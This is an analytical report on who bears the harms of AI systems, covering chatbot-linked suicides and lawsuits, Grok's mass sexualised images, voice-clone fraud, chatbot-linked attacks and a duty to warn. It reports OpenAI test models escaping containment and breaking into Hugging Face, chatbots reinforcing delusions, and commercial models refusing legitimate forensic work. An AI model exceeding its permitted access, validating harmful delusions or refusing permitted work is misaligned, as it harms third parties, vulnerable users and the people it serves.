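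The estimates also leave out how often people in crisis received a bad reply. OpenAI says its update cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate. If 3% of the 1.2 million users had been getting such a reply each week, the update would have reduced their number from 36,000 to 12,600. If the starting rate was 30%, 126,000 people a week would still be getting one. The test scores in the table do not supply the starting rate, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

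In August 2025, OpenAI's default model gave an acceptable reply in 27% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. About two months later the figure was 92%, which shows that a much safer model was feasible. People who used ChatGPT in between were exposed to a risk that the company soon found a way to reduce.

Outsiders cannot check the estimates without access to the conversations, and the models they cover are more than a year old. Independent figures mostly measure how much people use chatbots. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's media use, in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. From the same survey, they calculate that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with the AI as with friends. These figures measure exposure and are weak evidence of how many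 teenagers came to harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the online encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also say OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

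OpenAI said in a blog post on the day of the filing that its priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". In its answer to the court that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that those terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

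Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. Counting the good replies does not show whether the harmful ones contributed to the death.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT before any court had ruled on the claims. A week after the suit, it announced a 120-day programme that included stronger protections for teenagers and an option to add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had also begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

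In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with similar ones so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The proceedings were still at an early stage in August, when another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families have since sued, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

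### The Character.AI cases

The first widely reported case against Character.AI followed the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, but the parties later settled before the court reached their merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The court therefore made no finding on whether the chatbots had contributed to the death.

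Character.AI has since restricted minors' access to some chatbot features. A coalition of 40 state attorneys general objects that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for auction. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, with an offer it valued at more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said that users' safety had remained a priority and that the new owner was committed to the same standards. The court had yet to hold a hearing on the sale, according to The News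 International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The sale may expose users to a second harm. The auction included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. In some of the chats, children wrote about self-harm and suicide. Oregon's attorney general argues that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete the chats.

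### Do users accept the risk?

People are allowed to take risks for their own benefit, as climbers and motorcyclists do, and a chatbot's user has more say over their exposure to risk than someone who appears in a faked image. In the three-party model of decision-maker, beneficiary and risk-exposed, the user holds all three roles. But the developer is also a decision-maker, earns money from the user's exposure and knows more about the risk. The user's choice justifies the exposure only if the user understood the risk and could refuse it.

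OpenAI's terms did include a warning that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable", which the company cited when a radio host sued over false statements ChatGPT had made about him (Ballard Spahr, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024). A user who read this clause would know to expect invented facts and errors of reasoning, but would hardly learn that a chatbot might support a delusion for weeks, or that its safeguards might weaken as a conversation goes on. Adam Raine and his parents could not have considered OpenAI's crisis estimates either, because the company published them six months after he died.

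In lawsuits from October 2026, eight US states accuse OpenAI of misleading people, particularly parents, with unfounded claims of safety, and cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI has stated publicly that it trains its models to direct people to professional help and that they fail to behave as intended only "in some rare cases". If the states are right, even careful parents who gave permission did so based on bad information.

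Consent is weaker still when the user is a child. Williams and Scurrell write that children begin to understand other people's minds by about the age of five but take considerably longer to recognise the commercial motive behind a persuasive product. They note that existing child-protection codes therefore require producers to design for a child's age rather than assume the child has understood the risks. A rule that under-18s need a parent's permission does little if the company doesn't check users' ages, and the states allege that OpenAI took too few steps to do so.

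Adults in crisis are a harder case. Someone may understand a product when they sign up but lose that understanding six months later during a manic episode. If the chatbot has been worsening the mania, it has helped damage the judgment that was supposed to justify letting them take the risk. People with mental illnesses can generally consent, since most make sound decisions most of the time, and they may value having somewhere private to talk. A better safeguard would respond to signs of acute danger in the conversation, whatever the user's diagnosis.

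A product can leave one group of users worse off on average even if, as a company might argue, its total benefit is far larger than its harm. Suppose that in one year a chatbot gives each of its 100 million users $20 of value and causes 20 deaths. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the chatbot creates $2 billion of value and destroys $200 million. But if all 20 deaths occur among the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning, or 150,000 people, each of them faces a 1 in 7,500 chance of death. That is an expected loss of about $1,330 in return for the same $20. The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI, and the other inputs are hypothetical.

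On these numbers, the product benefits the average user but does vulnerable users far more harm than good. The average benefit would be a better defence if nobody could tell in advance who was at risk, as with a rare allergic reaction to a vaccine. But OpenAI's software can already identify many of the people at risk, although it makes errors, so the company could protect them without taking the product away from everyone else.

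### The case that chatbots help people in distress

Vulnerable users could gain far more than everyone else, although the calculation above assumes they gain the same. A chatbot is available at night and costs little, and it may be the first place where someone admits to suicidal thoughts. If the same product prevented 30 deaths among those 150,000 people while causing 20, withdrawing it would lead to 10 more deaths. A safer version might still prevent the 30 deaths while causing fewer than 20.

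OpenAI's evidence for this view is mainly about the quality of its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, an older model. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so professionals often differ about what a good reply is. They also judged only the text, and a reply that a psychiatrist approves of may not help the person who receives it.

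A randomised trial provides more direct evidence. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. But the researchers had built Therabot for treatment, and trial staff monitored the messages and could step in when a reply was unsafe. People who confide in a general-purpose chatbot usually don't have that protection.

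## When do the harms fall on people who never used the system?

Bystanders come to harm when a user makes a sexual image of them, when a fraudster uses a cloned voice or faked video to take their money, and when someone who has been consulting a chatbot attacks them. The evidence is strongest for sexual images, because the chatbot Grok posted millions of them publicly, where researchers could count them. Fraud victims rarely learn which software the fraudster used. Most of the public detail about chats that preceded killings comes from lawsuits and news reports.

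### The Grok image episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a stranger's picture, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to remove the person's clothes, or to put them in a bikini or a sexual pose. One existing photograph was enough to fabricate a realistic nude image or video of someone, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

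Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times. The article includes the newspaper's own estimate of how many were sexual and another from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. Bouchaud sampled a slightly earlier period in *Grok Unleashed*, for the research group AI Forensics.

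| Estimate by | Images examined | Dates of those images | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of whom appeared to be women |

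The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used AI in its count and found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, chance could shift the total of 3 million by only about 1%.

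The definition matters far more. The CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition doesn't depend on consent, so Musk's picture of himself would presumably count. The Times looked only for images of women, over a shorter period, which explains some of the difference between the two totals. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh, in a 24-hour count, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is about 112 a minute, compared with an average of 190 in the CCDH's estimate. All of these counts are enormous, though the exact total depends on what one calls sexual.

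The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling that count to all 4.6 million images gives 23,230, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone. Errors in judging age could widen the range.

None of the studies counted victims. Conger and colleagues offer a comparison with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for faked sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, Grok's 1.8 million images of women would show about 160,000 women. The true number could be much higher or lower, since users might have asked for dozens of versions of one photograph or a single version of each of many.

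The jump from 311,762 images to 4.4 million in nine days also suggests that Grok added to the risk from existing "nudifying" apps. Some users would have turned to one of those apps without Grok, but many probably would not have bothered. The apps also don't normally post the result underneath the victim's own photograph.

### Who the images showed, and who gained

According to Conger and colleagues, some of the women were well-known influencers, musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be everyday users of X. Some images seem meant to punish or humiliate. Users sexualised pictures of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis, according to one of Atherton's roundups for the AI Incident Database. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, became a target after criticising Musk and Grok. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault (Stanciuc, 2026,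 *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. In a lawsuit, she alleges that at users' request, Grok posted versions of it with the hijab and coat removed, and others with a racial slur written on her forehead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Her claims are unproven.

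The users got the pictures they wanted and X got traffic, but the women in the pictures gained nothing. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. On 8 January X limited image creation on the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported that Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this change "simply made that generation profitable", though X may have gained little from these subscriptions.

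### What safeguards Grok had

The company and the states suing it disagree about the safeguards. According to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company says that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output. It also says that people who made explicit images of minors or real people deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections.

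Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters, testing before release, outside evaluation and monitoring of the ways users had found around its limits. Virginia alleges that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, included instructions to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Virginia also says that most major developers had designed their products to refuse requests for sexual images, which, if true, shows that a stronger safeguard was feasible.

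The company's explanation may fit the most explicit material, since users did trade prompts for evading Grok's limits, but it doesn't fit most of the episode, in which people typed simple requests in public replies and Grok carried them out. Either way, the episode meets the definition of a safeguard failure, because a filter failed or a reasonable one was missing.

Other evidence suggests that the company gave the risk little attention. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its first three reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related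 system.

Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a US clearing house, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence about Grok than it looks, because the total includes ordinary material that users posted on X, and a company facing a scandal may report more.

In mid-January, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app could still "digitally undress" people. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according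 to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### What the people in the images could do

A victim could report the image, go to the police or sue. Al-Khatahtbeh says she reported the images of her around 2 January and that X at first hid them only from her. She went to the police the next day. About nine days later, she says, they advised her to make her account private. Even a quick removal would have come after other people had seen the pictures, and removals were often slow. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the CCDH identified were still publicly accessible a week or more later, according to Oregon's Department of Justice.

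Several women are suing xAI under pseudonyms in a proposed class action in California. In July the judge refused to make them reveal their names, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has generated (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

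Asato is suing in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Besides damages, she wants the court to make xAI install "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. If she wins, the order would protect only her, and others would have to bring their own cases or hope the same filter covered them.

xAI has also sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The person who typed the request clearly bears some of the blame. But users are numerous, often anonymous and seldom rich, so a victim whose only claim is against the user may recover nothing.

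Regulators reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, and 35 US attorneys general demanded that xAI stop generating the images and remove those that remained, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Formal decisions have taken much longer:

- **United Kingdom.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January and still listed it as open in October, after narrowing it to X's duties on illegal content. It can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)).
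- **European Union.** The European Commission had not decided its case by early December, according to Vergnolle. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week.
- **France.** The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation in May, which put investigating judges in charge of an existing inquiry into X. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).
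- **Minnesota.** A state ban on apps and websites that make such images, with fines of $500,000, began on 1 August. xAI tried to block it and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*.

Some of these laws protect bystanders poorly. Oregon and Virginia are suing under consumer protection statutes, which punish companies for misleading their customers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said the suit seeks justice for the millions of Virginians with accounts on X. A woman who has never had an account was not misled by X's promises, though Grok could undress her in a photograph just as easily. Britain's law mainly regulates services where users share content, and Ofcom has warned that it restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.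 The Minnesota and EU bans avoid this problem because they apply to the tool itself.

People harmed through less prominent tools may have only the user to pursue. Morgan Dorfman, a mother in Pennsylvania, told Silverman that her daughter's classmate had used an app called Movely to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls. Prosecutors charged the boy with harassment and, she said, offered him a diversionary programme.

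### Fraud with cloned voices and faked video

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person to read out any text in their voice. Some programs need only a few seconds of audio, which a fraudster can take from social media. In one common fraud, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and demands money at once. In another, a faked video shows a politician or celebrity recommending an investment.

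Reported losses run from a few thousand dollars to a person's life savings. Atherton lists a man in Washington state who lost $13,000 to someone using what seemed to be his daughter's voice, and a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to someone imitating a relative. Faked endorsements can cost more because the victim often pays repeatedly over weeks. A father in Somerset, England, lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the financial journalist Martin Lewis, and an older person in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a scheme using a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

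The best official total comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025. Losses in those complaints came to about $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in all reported losses. The AI total could be far too low, since victims may never realise that a convincing voice was cloned, and many victims report nothing. It could also include some frauds in which AI was only the bait, such as fake "AI trading" platforms.

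Businesses that carry a fraudster's message may also gain from the fraud. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission says that millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU, some with AI-generated impersonations of public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also says that Meta failed to adopt adequate measures even though the company had identified the risk in its annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings, and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

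Each fraud can have several kinds of victim. People whose faces or voices are faked lose control of their reputations, and doctors are frequent targets. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned of videos that seemed to show its clinicians endorsing weight-loss patches. A patient who believes such a video might lose money and delay proper treatment. Atherton also lists an AI-powered platform that scammers in Myanmar reportedly forced a trafficked worker to use, making that worker both a user and a victim.

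It is hard to say how much of this risk comes from frontier AI. None of the 27 titles in Atherton's fraud group for May to July 2026 mentions a frontier system by name. In a separate case, Google alleged that an operation called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and card details. Gemini has safeguards against fraud, but the code for a real parcel-tracking page looks much like the code for a fake one, so a filter that checks only the request may have little basis for blocking it.

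Cloned voices more often come from specialist tools with weaker controls. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025. Four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned, and some only asked the user to tick a box. Anyone with a suitable computer can also run free cloning software that has no filter. In 2024, OpenAI announced a tool that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, but held back its wide release because of the potential for misuse. This protected the public only partly, since fraudsters could use another product.

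Victims have little recourse against the maker of the tool, because they usually don't know who that is. They may recover money from their bank, though rules differ by country and having authorised the payment often counts against them. Police may never find the fraudster, who is often abroad.

### Attacks by people who had consulted a chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT about his belief that people were conspiring against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its partner Microsoft in a California court that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted and elaborated on his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him through a printer and had tried to poison him. The estate says Adams never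 used ChatGPT and did not know it was portraying her as a threat.

OpenAI called the killing heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. It also said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to help. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full conversations, so outsiders have seen mainly the extracts Soelberg posted online.

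The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 raises a different issue, because the main allegation is about information ChatGPT provided. The gunman killed two people, including Tiru Chabba, and injured six. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the suspect plan the attack, including by discussing weapons and when the student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, that it had given factual answers available from public sources, and that it had not encouraged violence.

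An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about violence and suspended the account in June 2025. Staff debated whether to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the RCMP after the shooting, and later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account.

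Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for OpenAI's failure to alert the police. The company said it had loosened its criteria for referring users to police and would have reported the account under the new ones. Families of the victims have sued, first in British Columbia and then in California, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. No jury has yet heard this case or the other two.

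| | Adams | Florida State | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT or OpenAI allegedly did | Reinforced delusions about the victim | Supplied information for planning | Saw warning signs and told nobody outside the company |
| Safeguard that might have helped | Training the model to challenge delusions | Refusing a suspicious series of questions | Reporting the account to police |
| Main doubt | Whether he would have killed her anyway | Whether a search engine would have served as well | Whether police would have stopped the attack |

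The doubt about marginal risk is strongest in the Florida State case. If the suspect could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes, refusing to answer would have achieved little. Someone who sees the whole conversation might still recognise an alarming pattern that separate searches would not reveal. A search engine is a poorer substitute in the Adams case, because it wouldn't have spent months agreeing with a son that his mother was dangerous.

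Atherton lists several other attacks. An attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a school stabbing that injured three pupils in Pirkkala, Finland, and a teenager in Israel allegedly consulted it before trying to stab a police officer. In Florida, someone reportedly asked it about disposing of a body before and after the killing of two doctoral students. These reports show that attackers use chatbots, which was bound to happen once hundreds of millions of people used them. In a country with 15,000 killings a year where a third of adults use a chatbot, about 5,000 of the killers would be users even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

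OpenAI gains from users' attention and subscriptions, and the user gets whatever they wanted from the conversation. The victims received neither benefit and could do nothing to protect themselves. Their families can sue, but must persuade a court to hold a company responsible for another person's crime.

### Must a company that sees warning signs alert anyone?

American law generally doesn't require people to rescue or warn strangers. The best-known exception began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

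In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim or calling the police. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

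The argument for extending the rule to AI companies goes like this:

1. A company that has read a credible threat knows something that the potential victim cannot find out.
2. A warning costs the company little compared with the life it might save.
3. The company has a continuing relationship with the user, can control their access to its product, and may have helped increase the danger.
4. So the company should take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim.

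The third premise is the weakest. A therapist has clinical training, meets the patient and accepts responsibility for their care. An AI company typically has only text from a stranger, who may be lying, joking or writing a novel. But some users confide in a chatbot for hours a day, so the company may hold a much longer record of someone's thoughts than any therapist does. Adams's estate also says ChatGPT made its user worse, while a therapist can have a duty without having harmed the patient.

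In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already done the hard work of finding and assessing the conversations, and it thought them serious enough to suspend the account. But suspending an account doesn't alert anyone who could intervene, and the user can open another.

However, the rule for therapists may be too narrow for most of these cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and killed one soon after his release. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Adams was easy to identify, and if her son told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt her, her case resembles Tarasoff's. But a person planning a school shooting may never name a victim. A duty that covered school shootings would have to include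 threats to a place or a group, and the warning would naturally go to the police.

#### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If they learn that a conversation may go to the police, some will stop talking, including people with violent thoughts whom a chatbot might have persuaded to get help. Justice William Clark similarly warned in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients would avoid treatment or hide what mattered most.

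Some evidence supports Clark's fear. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states over time in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Other differences between the states might explain part of the result. The finding also applies imperfectly to chatbots, because therapy can reduce a patient's violence and nobody has shown that confiding in ChatGPT does. If a chatbot is reinforcing a user's delusions, ending the conversation could make other people safer.

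#### False alarms

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in screening for suicidal users, because planned attacks are much rarer. Suppose 800 of a company's 800 million users are planning a serious attack, and a detector flags 80% of them and 1 in 10,000 of the other users. It would produce 640 correct alerts and about 80,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct.

Human reviewers could make these alerts much more accurate. If they kept 90% of the correct alerts and discarded 99% of the false ones, police would receive 576 correct reports and about 800 false ones. Many investigators would welcome that ratio. But these numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether reviewers could be that accurate from text alone. Each false report might also send armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill and has threatened nobody.

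From 2025, xAI, the maker of Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house, and fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable because the rest lacked information that investigators needed, according to Oregon's complaint. A duty to report threats of violence, backed by heavy penalties, could also produce many reports that investigators can't act on, since a company would be safer reporting everything than explaining later why it had not reported a conversation.

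#### Surveillance

The surveillance objection depends on how lawmakers write the duty. If it covers only threats that a company knows about, the company can avoid it by monitoring less. Extending it to threats that the company should have known about means the company has to monitor everyone's conversations, including those of journalists, patients and political dissidents. Governments could then demand the same system for other purposes, and some might treat a plan for a peaceful protest as a threat. Careful attackers could avoid monitoring by running a model on their own computers, while ordinary users would still be monitored.

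US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but gives them no general duty to search for it. For threats of violence, the law allows communications providers to disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It remains an open question whether the law should ever require disclosure in these cases.

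The case is fairly strong for a narrow duty that applies when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the user is seriously threatening an identifiable person, place or group. This would expose few conversations that company staff had not already read, and the human review would remove most false alarms. It might not have helped Adams, since there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI had read her son's chats before he killed her. If the duty let the company set the threshold, it would have changed nothing at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's reviewers had read those conversations and decided that they fell short of its threshold.

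## Who bears the cost when AI-enabled intrusions hit outside organisations?

An organisation that an AI system breaks into usually pays for its own investigation and repairs, even if it has never dealt with the company that made the AI. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The harm came before any release and involved no user. Criminals and spies have also used AI models to attack organisations, and many more organisations have to pay for defence.

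### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test's containment failed, and between 10 and 12 July the models got into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

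Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They worked around the clock, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

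At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew who the attacker was. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the models' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, about nine days after the worst of the intrusion. A week later OpenAI (2026) added that the models had got into accounts on other services and said it was notifying the services' owners.

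| Who was affected | What happened | What it left them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models ran commands on dozens of servers and took limited private data | Investigate, rebuild, replace credentials |
| Hugging Face's users | The platform they relied on was compromised | Replace tokens and check accounts |
| Owners of private test data on the platform | Models copied some of the data into a public dataset | Perhaps replace the test, if its answers are now public |
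| Customers of other online services | Models used or read four accounts on four services | Secure the accounts |

The last column is partly inference, since most of these people have not described their losses. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. If the intruding AI models had altered a popular file, the damage could have spread to thousands of organisations that download it.

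Safeguards on other AI products made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A smaller company might not have had the hardware or expertise to do this. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but the episode shows that filters can also cause harm when they block legitimate requests.

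OpenAI also bore costs when it paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost to its research. But OpenAI had chosen to run the test and stood to learn from it, while Hugging Face had no say in it. The public also had a stake in the test, because developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

The strongest argument for OpenAI bearing the cost is that it could have prevented the intrusion fairly cheaply, while Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's monitoring or its handling of earlier incidents. The company says the monitoring it later put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did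 not understand how serious this was.

### The request for $100 million of computing

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he asked OpenAI for the full record of what the AI agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

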